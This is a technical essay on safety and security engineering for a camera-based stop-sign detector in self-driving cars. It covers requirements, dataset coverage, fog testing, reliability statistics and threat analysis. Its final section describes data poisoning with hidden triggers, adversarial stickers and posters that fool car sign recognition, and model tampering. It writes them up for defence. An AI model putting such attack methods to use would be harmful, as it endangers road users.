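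A performance requirement that doesn't state its operating conditions could mean one score over all conditions or a separate score in each, and these scores can differ greatly. In an experiment in *CUBICS*, a detector found 65% of the people in a set of road images, but only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends stating the operating conditions in each performance requirement, which removes the ambiguity.

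The levels also need measurable definitions. If "high" fog means that visibility is 50 metres, no camera will detect a sign at 80 metres, however much training data is used, so the car has to compensate. With the braking and decision time assumed above, it could stop within 50 metres from about 30 mph, so the vehicle's designers could limit its speed in fog. They could also exclude such fog from the operating domain. Hawkins suggests that the image clean-up software could reject unsuitable images, such as those that are too dark, and trigger a safe state in the car.

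Hawkins describes the table as simplified. A real team would need to extend it, because it leaves out snow, dirt on the lens and motion blur, all of which can be expected when driving in Britain.

### Requirements on the data

The images have to contain what the model needs to learn, so Hawkins derives data requirements from the model requirements under four headings.

| Criterion | Requirement | How Hawkins's example meets it |
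|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the car's own camera; all signs are ones found on UK roads | The cameras are comparable and have the same resolution; the team removes irrelevant German signs |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | The team trains its labellers and checks random samples |
| Balance | Every sign in the British regulations has the same number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and uses fewer speed limit signs |
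| Completeness | Samples cover each viable combination of conditions | The team compares the images with the table of conditions and adds synthetic ones |

The accuracy requirement affects safety. If a van hides half of a sign and the labeller draws a box around only the visible half, the detector learns to draw boxes half as wide as they should be. A car that judges distance by width would then place the sign twice as far away as it is.

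The balance requirement is less convincing. Missing a stop sign is usually more dangerous than missing a warning about deer, so there is a good case for collecting more examples of stop signs. Merging classes is reasonable only if the car should react to all of them in the same way.

Counting images also overstates their variety. Hawkins's collection has about 52,000 images from German roads in 43 classes. Hawkins doesn't name it, but these figures match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection that *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes. Stallkamp and colleagues took 30 images of each physical sign as their car drove past, so the 51,840 images show only 1,728 signs. If the classes were equally large, each would have about 1,200 images but only 40 different signs.

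Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. Picking those images at random from the public collection would put almost every physical sign in both the development set and the test set, which would inflate the scores. Stallkamp and colleagues avoided this by keeping all images of each physical sign in the same set. The data requirements should state this rule explicitly.

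The public collection is also limited because each image is a close crop of a single sign, according to its web page from the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum. A model can learn from these images to tell signs apart, but not to find them in a full camera frame. A companion collection contains full scenes, but *Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System using Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the collection's 900 images provided only 32 stop signs for training.

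### What counts as a viable combination

The table of conditions allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304 cases, more than the number of images. The public collection happens to contain 1,728 physical signs, an average of one per combination across all classes. The real coverage is much worse because Stallkamp and colleagues recorded about ten hours of video, all in daytime, and a third of the combinations are dark.

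"Viable" has to mean that the combination can occur in the operating domain, whether or not anyone has photographed it. If it meant "available", any dataset would meet the requirement.

Suppose the team rules out glare in darkness, dense fog or heavy rain because the sun isn't visible then, which leaves 918 combinations. This rule would remove cases that drivers meet every winter evening, because oncoming headlights also cause glare, especially at night. Each exclusion needs a written reason that somebody else has reviewed.

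Even 918 combinations are too many to fill with real images for every class. Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of conditions, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign, instead of every full combination. For this table, 25 well-chosen combinations include every pair, while covering every set of three conditions takes at least 64. However, some failures may occur only when three conditions are present at once. Hawkins's verification data includes combinations like this, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light, because experts considered them difficult. A team could cover all pairs and then add the larger combinations it identified in its hazard analysis.

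Synthetic images can fill some of the gaps. Hawkins's example uses simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) presents an entirely synthetic collection with 500 images of each of 211 German signs, which solves the balance problem. But a program that draws rain over a dry scene may leave out the drops on the windscreen and the reflections on the road. The requirement should therefore set a minimum number of real images for each important condition, so that the team can check whether the model does as well on real images as on synthetic ones.

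### German images for British roads

Removing the German signs that mean nothing in Britain leaves only relevant images, but it doesn't add the missing British signs. For example, the 43 classes in the public collection don't include a 40 limit, which is common on British roads. A "50" sign looks much the same in both countries, but it means 50 km/h in Germany and 50 mph in Britain, so the software that uses the detector's output has to know which country the car is in.

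Small differences in sign design can also reduce a model's accuracy. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, trained 108 models on synthetic images. The Austrian and German versions were identical except for the pictograms, which a human driver from either country would understand at once. The models did poorly on designs they hadn't trained on. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, likewise describe failure in new regions as a common problem. They list a public collection of British signs, but it has only 2,217 images in eight classes.

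Stop signs are probably the easiest case. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) merged American and German stop sign images because the signs look the same, and British stop signs are also red octagons with the word "STOP". Maletzky and colleagues expect differences between pictograms to affect detection less than classification, because a detector probably relies mainly on a sign's shape, but they didn't test this.

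The surroundings still differ because British drivers keep left, so most signs are on the other side of the frame. Flipping German images would move the signs but also reverse the lettering. A team could reasonably start with German stop signs, but it needs British road scenes to show that the detector works in Britain. It could test the camera requirement at the same time by filming each sign with both the old and new cameras.

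### Deriving the numbers for an aircraft

Hawkins explains which factors determine the 95% and the 0.90 but doesn't show the calculation. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows such a calculation for a system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew if they approach a restricted area. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so a failure to warn them counts as minor, and the limit for such failures is 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety analysis used this limit to allow 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight for missed signs. Pai uses half of that, 2 × 10⁻⁴, because an aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average.

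The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots. With three seconds for the pilot to react and braking at 6 m/s², it needs 66 metres to stop. The detector has to work from 85 metres, which leaves about 1.2 seconds, and in this time it processes 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them, so it fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, then

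P(no confirmation) = Σ (i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the probability of failure to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The model therefore needs a recall of at least 0.9 in tests.

The margin also determines how many test images the team needs. Pai allows the measured miss rate to differ from the true one by half the margin, ε = 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012, and accepts a probability of δ = 0.001 that the difference is larger. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives the number of independent samples:

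n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²) ≈ 26,393

The bound is conservative because it holds for any distribution of errors. But it requires independent samples, so 12 images from each of 2,200 approaches would not meet this requirement.

The method's main advantage is that anyone can trace the 0.9 back to the safety objective and challenge each step. Pai challenges an earlier analysis of the same system in this way. That analysis used a different probability distribution and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections needed for confirmation. By Pai's formula, those values give a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the objective. The method doesn't yet cover false detections, and Pai notes that this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

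Pai also acknowledges that successive images aren't independent. It justifies the formula on the grounds that it is used only to set requirements, which the team must then verify with realistic, correlated images. This is only partly convincing. If the detector misses 10% of signs in all 12 images and finds the others every time, it meets the requirement for single images, but the system fails on 10% of approaches, 500 times the objective. The aircraft is still protected because Pai keeps the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit as a separate requirement, which such a detector would not meet.

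In the stop-sign example, the detector must be correct in at least 10 of 20 frames to recognize a sign, and it may miss at most one sign in 20,000. Under Pai's formula, it could then miss 15% of frames. Hawkins's limit of 5% is stricter, but neither limit is safe if the misses are concentrated on a few signs. In the worst case, the detector would have to be right in 99.995% of frames.

To measure whether misses are concentrated, the team needs data that consists of complete approaches to each sign, with the frames in order. This should be a data requirement too. The test set of the public German collection, where this matters most, would not meet the requirement, because Stallkamp and colleagues shuffled the images so that nobody could tell which ones showed the same sign.

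## Testing the component and deciding how much testing is enough

A limit of one missed stop sign in 20,000 is useful only if the team can check whether its detector meets it. Testing starts with the model alone and ends with the complete car. The early tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but some faults don't appear until all the parts work together.

### From test images to the finished car

In Hawkins's example, people who took no part in developing the detector put together the verification data. This protects against honest mistakes as well as cheating. If developers dropped every image in which the edge of the frame cuts through a sign, because such images crashed their training program, they would probably drop them from the test set too. Outsiders wouldn't know about the crash, so they would have no such reason to leave those images out. They may still share other blind spots with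 the developers, for instance if they film with the same camera on the same roads.

Paterson and colleagues recommend gathering verification data with an "adversarial mindset" and including more difficult cases than the car will normally meet. Such data is good for finding weaknesses, and separate scores for fog, darkness and hidden signs show where they are. But the overall score doesn't show how often the detector will fail in use. To estimate that, testers need a sample of signs in the proportions in which drivers meet them, which is poor for finding weaknesses because it contains few rare cases. If one sign in 500 stands in fog at dusk, a random sample of 1,000 signs will contain about two of them. The team therefore needs both kinds of data and should keep the results separate.

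Robustness tests gradually change one property of an image, such as its sharpness, until the detector fails. They show how much change the detector can tolerate, but only for changes that somebody has thought of and can simulate. Changes that an attacker would choose require separate tests.

A simulator can run 10,000 approaches to a junction overnight, including ones that would be too dangerous to stage with real people. It can also reveal faults in how the parts interact, such as a database that drops a sign whenever a lorry briefly hides it. The results depend on how accurately the camera and surroundings are simulated. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, for example, assumed ideal sensors. One check is to rebuild 200 filmed approaches in the simulator and compare the results sign by sign. If the detector misses 12 signs in the films and 12 different signs in the simulator, the simulator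 doesn't reproduce what makes the detector fail.

Engineers then install the model on the car's own computer, and this step may change the model. In the example by Paterson and colleagues, the computer needs a lighter software library that stores the parameters less precisely, so the engineers rerun the verification tests on that computer. The computer's speed also matters. The decision component described earlier needs correct results from 10 of the 20 frames it gets before the car has to brake. If the computer overheats and processes only half the frames, all 10 have to be correct. If the model misses 5% of frames independently, the car would then miss 40% of signs even though the model is as accurate as before, and a test on a cool workbench wouldn't reveal the problem.

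Validating the whole product can show that its requirements were incomplete. Paterson and colleagues mention a hazard in a prostate cancer diagnosis system that nobody identified until the system was deployed. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. But validation trials are usually too small to measure rare failures. If 50 people each drive 800 miles, they will pass about 8,000 stop signs. A car that misses signs at four times the allowed rate would still have a 20% chance of completing the trial without a miss.

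### What a haze level of 0.5 means on the road

Fog was a particular concern in Hawkins's example because the sign detector depends on a camera. The aim was to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Testers added increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images, and the chosen model met the required mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

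The method comes from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. It mixes every pixel with a single fog colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × fog colour

At a haze level ε of 0, the image is unchanged, and at 1 it shows only fog. At 0.5, half of the original contrast remains. The formula applies the same haze to a sign at 10 metres as to one at 80 metres, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A haze level therefore describes real road conditions only when it is paired with a distance.

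A rough conversion is possible. Meteorologists commonly define visibility, V, as the distance at which about 5% of the light from an object still gets through. In even fog, the haze level for a sign at distance d is then

ε = 1 − 0.05^(d/V)

For a sign 80 metres away, a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. Britain's Highway Code requires headlights when visibility falls below about 100 metres. In fog that dense, the haze level at 80 metres is 0.91, far beyond the point where the detector stopped meeting its requirement. The level drops to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres from the sign. With the braking and decision time assumed earlier, the car could stop in that distance from about 18 mph. The test result would support driving at 40 mph in light fog, but not in fog dense enough to require headlights.

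Even this is probably optimistic because artificial haze, like synthetic rain, leaves out some real effects, such as headlights reflecting back at the camera. It also starts from a clear picture, so it preserves faint differences between pixels that camera noise would hide in real fog. The team could check the conversion by filming signs in real fog and measuring the visibility at the same time. To support the comparison with a competent driver, the team would also have to show the same scenes to people.

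Paterson and colleagues present the same test in their 2025 paper and call the plot an "illustrative example". They conclude only that the detector would meet its robustness requirement if fog in normal operation stayed below the tested level. The 0.5 is best read as a demonstration of the method rather than as evidence about a real detector.

*DeepCert* tested small classifiers on 32 × 32 pixel images of seven classes of German speed limit sign, so the models didn't have to find the signs. The results still contain two useful warnings. The model with the highest accuracy on clear images (98.8%) was less accurate than one with 98.4% once the haze level exceeded about 0.7. One class of sign also seemed almost unaffected by haze, but only because both models assigned blank, fog-coloured images to that class.

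Testing one haze level also doesn't rule out a failure at a lower one. Formal verification can, because it proves that no haze level up to a given limit changes the model's answer for a particular image. In *DeepCert*, Paterson and colleagues tried this on 30 images with two of the small models and found the same limits as in ordinary tests. Such proofs take a lot of computing, and the 2025 paper describes them as impractical for many networks used in industry. They also apply only to the haze formula, so they don't establish whether real fog would change the answer.

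### How many tests without a failure

Suppose that a detector fails in a share p of cases and that the tests are independent. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is the highest acceptable failure rate and C is the desired confidence, the team wants a detector with that failure rate to pass with a probability of at most 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and remembering that both are negative, gives the number of tests:

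n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 95% confidence, the team needs 299 tests without a failure, because ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1. This is the same calculation as for the batch of labels. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the team needs 29,956 tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, the number of tests needed is approximately three divided by the failure rate.

The 95% means that a detector with a failure rate right at the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It isn't the probability that the detector is good enough. Many good detectors would fail the test too. To have a 95% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure, a detector needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 5,800, which is 58 times lower than the limit.

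For the limit of one missed stop sign in 20,000, the formula gives 59,914 approaches. At 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, that is about 300,000 miles, or 15,000 miles for each of 20 test cars. This is expensive but feasible. The testing supports the limit only if the cars miss no signs, each approach is an independent test, and the test roads resemble the roads on which customers will drive.

If the detector fails once in 299 tests, the confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100 drops from 95% to 80%. The team can instead decide in advance to run 473 tests and allow one failure, which keeps the confidence at 95%. For a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, such a plan needs about 47,400 tests. If the team retrains the detector to fix the failure, the count starts again, because tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*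 (2021) points out.

**Repeated scenes.** A team might collect 30,000 frames by filming 1,000 approaches with 30 frames each. If the frames of an approach all succeed or fail together, the team has only 1,000 independent tests. Passing them all supports a failure rate of 1 in 334, not 1 in 10,000. When frames are only partly alike, statisticians often use the approximation

effective number of tests = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

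where m is the number of frames per approach and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 frames are worth about 1,900 tests. The awkward part is that a test without failures contains no information about how failures cluster, so ρ has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier versions of the detector. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) instead treats the chance that one failure follows another as a second unknown, about which the assessor has to state some beliefs.

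**Unrepresentative sampling.** Heavy rain might affect 2% of the signs that customers pass but only 0.2% of the signs in a test, because test drivers prefer dry weather. About 60 of 29,956 tests would then be in heavy rain. Passing those 60 only shows that the failure rate in heavy rain is below about 1 in 20, and adding more dry tests doesn't lower that limit. Failures in heavy rain could therefore affect 1 in 1,000 of all the signs that customers pass (2% × 1/20), which is ten times the failure rate that the test seemed to rule out.

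### Failure rates that testing can't reach

The most critical systems must fail far less often than a stop-sign detector. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

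Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what someone who knows nothing else about a system can conclude from a period without failures. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, they put the probability that it will run for another t hours at

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and only a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. It would have to run for a billion hours without a failure to have a 50% chance of surviving another billion.

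Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. Testers can remove the common faults quickly, but each remaining one takes longer and longer to find.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating the most critical software, but another part of the standard notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

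These papers are about conventional software, but their arithmetic applies however the system was developed. Testing is still useful for the sign detector. One missed sign per 100,000 miles is about one in 3,300 hours at an average of 30 mph, and a test fleet can drive enough hours to measure that rate. It is harder to show by testing that the whole car rarely kills anyone.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

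Engineers know something about a car before it goes on public roads, and they can combine that knowledge with test results. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend and make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Their limit is the American rate for human drivers in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Without prior beliefs, it takes 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car meets this limit. Their assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car is at least a hundred times safer than that. The method assumes that if this belief is wrong, the car is only just over the limit, because such a car is the hardest to tell from a good one. After n miles without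 a death, the probability that the car meets the limit is then at least

0.9 × (1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 × (1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ]

where p is the limit of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and ε is the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. This reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of the original distance. An assessor who is only 10% sure at the start needs 476 million miles, more than someone who uses no prior beliefs. For the stop signs, the same 90% belief would reduce the number of approaches from about 59,900 to 15,100.

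The saving depends on whether the 90% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of n past projects, the probability that it will succeed in the next one is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), again assuming no other knowledge. Justifying 90% would therefore take eight successes in eight projects. Someone would also have to know that each of the eight cars was a hundred times safer than human drivers, and showing that by driving alone would take 27 billion miles per car. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more practical source of confidence, a simple safety subsystem without machine learning that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

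A single death changes the result drastically. By the same method, an assessor who was 90% sure would need about 1.6 billion miles to regain 95% confidence. The stated beliefs allow that a car meeting its goal might almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this car didn't meet it. The right worst case also depends on what is being measured. Zhao and colleagues warn that assumptions that are pessimistic for one measure of reliability can be optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore derive worst cases specifically for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

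A different reply uses the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in practice. Pai describes work by Dong, Zhao and co-authors that uses this profile to define the reliability of image classifiers. Each kind of input counts in proportion to its frequency, as in the earlier example of dark frames. Testers can then put most of their effort into kinds of input that are common or that the model handles badly, instead of collecting thousands more easy images. This approach is weak on inputs that nobody has sampled. If one sign in 10,000 is of a type that the team has never tested, such as a temporary stop sign on a trailer, the team can't show an overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000, even if the detector is perfect on all other signs.

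Driving records partly avoid this problem, because real traffic supplies the inputs. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. Even if nobody had died in a crash on those miles, they would be less than half of the 275 million. They would exceed the 69 million, but that figure applies only if the assessor had good reason to be 90% sure in advance and the cars and their surroundings had stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues show that a company that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death still needs 19 million miles in another city if it is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for its cars, and 170 million if it is only 80% sure. Driving records are more informative about minor crashes and injuries, which are common enough to count. However, they describe the whole car, so a supplier can't use them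 to show that its sign detector works in someone else's car.

### When the target stays out of reach

If the team can't show that the detector is good enough, it can require less of it, most simply by narrowing the operating domain. Hawkins suggests that the car might operate only up to a certain level of fog. A car travelling at 40 mph would need visibility of about 350 metres, by the conversion above. The car then has to measure visibility and respond safely when it drives into a fog bank. A narrower domain also removes difficult cases, but the team still needs 59,914 test approaches within the new limits.

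Another option is a second channel that looks for stop signs separately. If each channel misses one sign in 100 and the misses are independent, both will miss one sign in 10,000. But if the second channel misses a fifth of the signs that the first one misses, both will miss one in 500. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. A sign behind a branch is hard for any camera to see, so a second neural network trained on similar images may add little.

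Testing can't easily show whether the channels are independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than if the failures were independent, yet testers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely never see it happen. It is better to choose channels that fail for different reasons. For example, a map of known stop signs works in fog, but it doesn't contain a sign that road workers put up this morning. A car that brakes whenever either channel reports a sign will also brake for every false report from either one.

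A monitor can check for input that differs from the training data and make the car slow down. False alarms are the main difficulty. If one approach in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 90% of those but also raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary approaches, more than nine in ten alarms will be false. Engineers will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which will make it miss more of the unfamiliar approaches. The monitor also doesn't help when the detector fails on something familiar, such as a half-hidden sign.

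The monitor itself needs testing, which is harder than it looks. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that if a monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, this doesn't show that braking was necessary. Testers have to work out what would have happened if the car had not braked, and the result depends on their model of the traffic.

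After a monitor's first failure, an assessor's calculated confidence can depend on how much detail the log records. If the log records only that the monitor failed, a finite number of further correct decisions restores the required 95% confidence. If it also records whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger, an assessor with the same prior beliefs may never regain that confidence. Those beliefs allow for a good monitor that almost never makes that kind of mistake, so seeing one is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor with the less detailed log may therefore be far too optimistic while believing that the calculation is cautious. Teams should record the type of every failure from the start. Assessors should say how rare they think each type could be, because an assessor who can justify a minimum probability for both types can regain confidence after a failure.

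Finally, the maker can leave a human in control. A driver who is already watching the road may well see a stop sign that the detector missed, but the car can't warn the driver about a sign it hasn't detected. Even a warning 80 metres before the sign would come too late. If the driver takes three seconds to react, as Pai assumes for pilots, a car at 40 mph travels 54 metres before it starts to brake and needs another 53 metres to stop comfortably. Braking twice as hard would still take the car just past the sign. Drivers can also come to rely too much on the detector, so the maker has to test the driver and the detector together, over drives long enough for attention to fade.

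## Protecting the component from attack

The 59,914 test approaches support a limit of one missed stop sign in 20,000 only if they resemble the approaches that customers make. An attacker can break that condition by altering a sign, which a car may then miss even if it passed every test. More test driving wouldn't help much, because test drivers would hardly ever meet an altered sign by chance.

The tests also have to be independent. An ordinary miss typically affects a few cars at one junction, but a pattern that hides a sign from one car will probably hide it from every car with the same detector, and the attacker can copy the pattern to other junctions. Safeguards against random hardware faults depend on a similar assumption. Some safety chips run each calculation on two processor cores and compare the results, because a stray particle is unlikely to disturb both cores in the same way.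 But Breier and Hou (2026) point out in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that researchers have deliberately disrupted such chips, including ones certified to the highest integrity level of ISO 26262.

### What attackers can change

Someone who can alter the training data can teach the detector a hidden weakness, an attack called data poisoning. For example, the detector might work normally but fail when a stop sign carries a particular mark. This undermines the claim that the data are accurate. The label inspection described earlier allows up to 1% of labels to be wrong. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but in a batch of 80,000 labels it could let an attacker choose 800 of them. If the attacker can also alter the verification data, the test results no longer support any claim.

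An attacker can create misleading inputs by altering the scene rather than the detector, for instance by putting up a roadside poster or placing stickers on a sign. Such inputs undermine the claim that the miss rate measured in tests also holds on the road.

An attacker can also tamper with the model by changing its parameters, its settings or the code around it, either at the manufacturer or in the car. The test results may still be correct, but for a different model from the one in the car. Stealing a model can lead to missed signs indirectly, because the thief can try out patterns on the copy in private until one works. This undermines any argument that attacks are unlikely because outsiders don't know how the detector works.

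A compromised supplier can cause most of these problems before the maker is involved. A pretrained model with a hidden weakness would pass the maker's acceptance tests because it behaves normally on ordinary images, so the maker's claims can be no stronger than its reasons for trusting the supplier.

### Stickers against four cars on sale

Most experiments with misleading signs use research models, but *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular cars from model years 2023 and 2024. The team drove the cars at 5 mph across a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, past stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs with stickers on them. The stickers came from three attack methods in earlier papers. The team didn't know how the cars' software worked, so it designed the stickers to fool two public detection models and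 checked whether they also fooled the cars.

The team tried 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model, with three runs each. In 28 of them, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, one of the cars missed the stop sign in all three runs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the earlier papers had reported for attacks on unfamiliar models. The rate for stop signs alone was higher, at two in 12, because only two of the cars recognised stop signs at all.

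The car that missed the altered stop signs had recognised every unaltered one, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the weakness. But three runs are too few to measure an attack's reliability well. At 95% confidence, an attack that fails in all three could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, and one that succeeds in all three could have a rate as low as 37%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains why many of the attacks failed. After detecting a sign, three of the four cars remembered it until they passed its position, even if the team had hidden it a minute earlier. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each of ten moments, it will hide the sign for the whole approach only about 35% of the time. Memory can't be the full explanation,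 however. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs, and the one that missed them under attack had this memory, while the other didn't.

Memory makes the opposite attack, getting a car to see a sign that isn't there, easier. If a car has an independent 10% chance at each of ten moments of mistaking a poster for a stop sign, it will do so at least once in 65% of approaches, and then remember the sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) created patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. These succeeded in 97% of tests on cars from two major brands. In simulation, they always caused an unnecessary emergency stop. The two experiments used different attacks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a maker that prepares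 only for hidden signs may be overlooking the easier attack.

### Threat analysis for the stop-sign detector

ISO/SAE 21434 is the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Its threat analysis has seven activities, which a team could apply to the detector as follows:

1. **Identify the assets.** These include the training data, the model, the camera images and the detections that the model passes on. All of them need protection against unauthorised changes.
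2. **Describe the damage and the threats.** The damage is that the car drives through a junction without stopping. One threat is that somebody alters a stop sign so that the detector misses it.
3. **Rate the impact.** The scale runs from negligible to severe and covers safety, money, operation and privacy. A crash at a junction can kill people, so the impact is severe.
4. **Work out the attack paths.** For example, the attacker designs a pattern, prints it and sticks it on the sign.
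5. **Rate the feasibility of each path**, from very low to high.
6. **Combine impact and feasibility** into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. **Decide on the treatment.** The maker can avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

Feasibility is the hardest of these to rate. In one of the standard's example methods, the team adds up points for what an attack requires. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low and 25 or more very low. The table applies the method to two hypothetical attackers, one who has to invent the sticker and one who copies a published design.

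| Factor | Inventor | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 24 | 2 |
| Feasibility | Low | High |
| Risk value, with severe impact | 3 | 5 |

The last row uses the standard's example risk values, as described in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025). The risk rises from 3 to 5 when somebody publishes a working design, even though the car has not changed. The team therefore has to repeat the analysis when new attacks appear.

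A simpler method in the standard rates the feasibility of an attack only by how close the attacker has to get. Every attack that needs physical access is rated very low, so a team that put stickers in this category would arrive at a risk value of 2. Breier and Hou criticise both methods. The simpler one doesn't account for how well the component resists attack, and the result of the points method depends heavily on who the attackers are and how much they already know. For attacks on chips, they propose giving a design no credit for resistance until there is evidence for it. This rule is sensible for detectors too. For example, the 28 combinations that failed in the car park don't justify rating an attack on a different car as infeasible.

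A vandal can steal a stop sign without knowing anything about machine learning, so an expensive defence against stickers designed to fool the component gains little if theft achieves the same result. However, drivers and road workers will notice a missing sign, whereas a sticker that looks like graffiti might stay up for months. The best treatments work against both attacks. For example, a car could use a map of known stop signs to stop where a sign is missing or unreadable.

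The maker could avoid the risk by dropping automatic braking for stop signs, share it through an agreement with the map supplier, or retain it and record why. It could also reduce the risk by training the detector to resist stickers, but this is only a partial solution. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), four hardened models correctly read a speed limit sign with stickers on it in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 of 16 for ordinary versions. All 16 cases came from photographs taken at just four distances, the farthest under five metres. The stickers were not designed to defeat the hardened models, so an attacker who knew about the hardening might do better.

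### Connecting the threat analysis to the hazard analysis and the QMS

The threat analysis and the hazard analysis should use the same list of harmful outcomes. According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), the criteria for rating impact in ISO/SAE 21434 derive from ISO 26262. If safety engineers have rated a missed stop sign as life-threatening, the security team shouldn't rate the same event as moderate just because a sticker caused it. The team also shouldn't lower the exposure rating because attacks seem rare. Exposure measures how often a car is in the situation, and cars approach junctions often.

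Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, carry out the safety and security analyses together for the neural networks in a self-driving car, starting from a shared description of the system and then comparing the results. In their view, accepting impossible objects, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, has a fairly low impact on safety but is a larger security problem, because an attacker can insert such objects on purpose.

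Some of their ratings fit some companies better than others. They rate the feasibility of poisoning the training data as high because manipulated images are easy to inject. That is plausible if a company collects images from the internet, but less so if it films its own and lets only three people change the collection.

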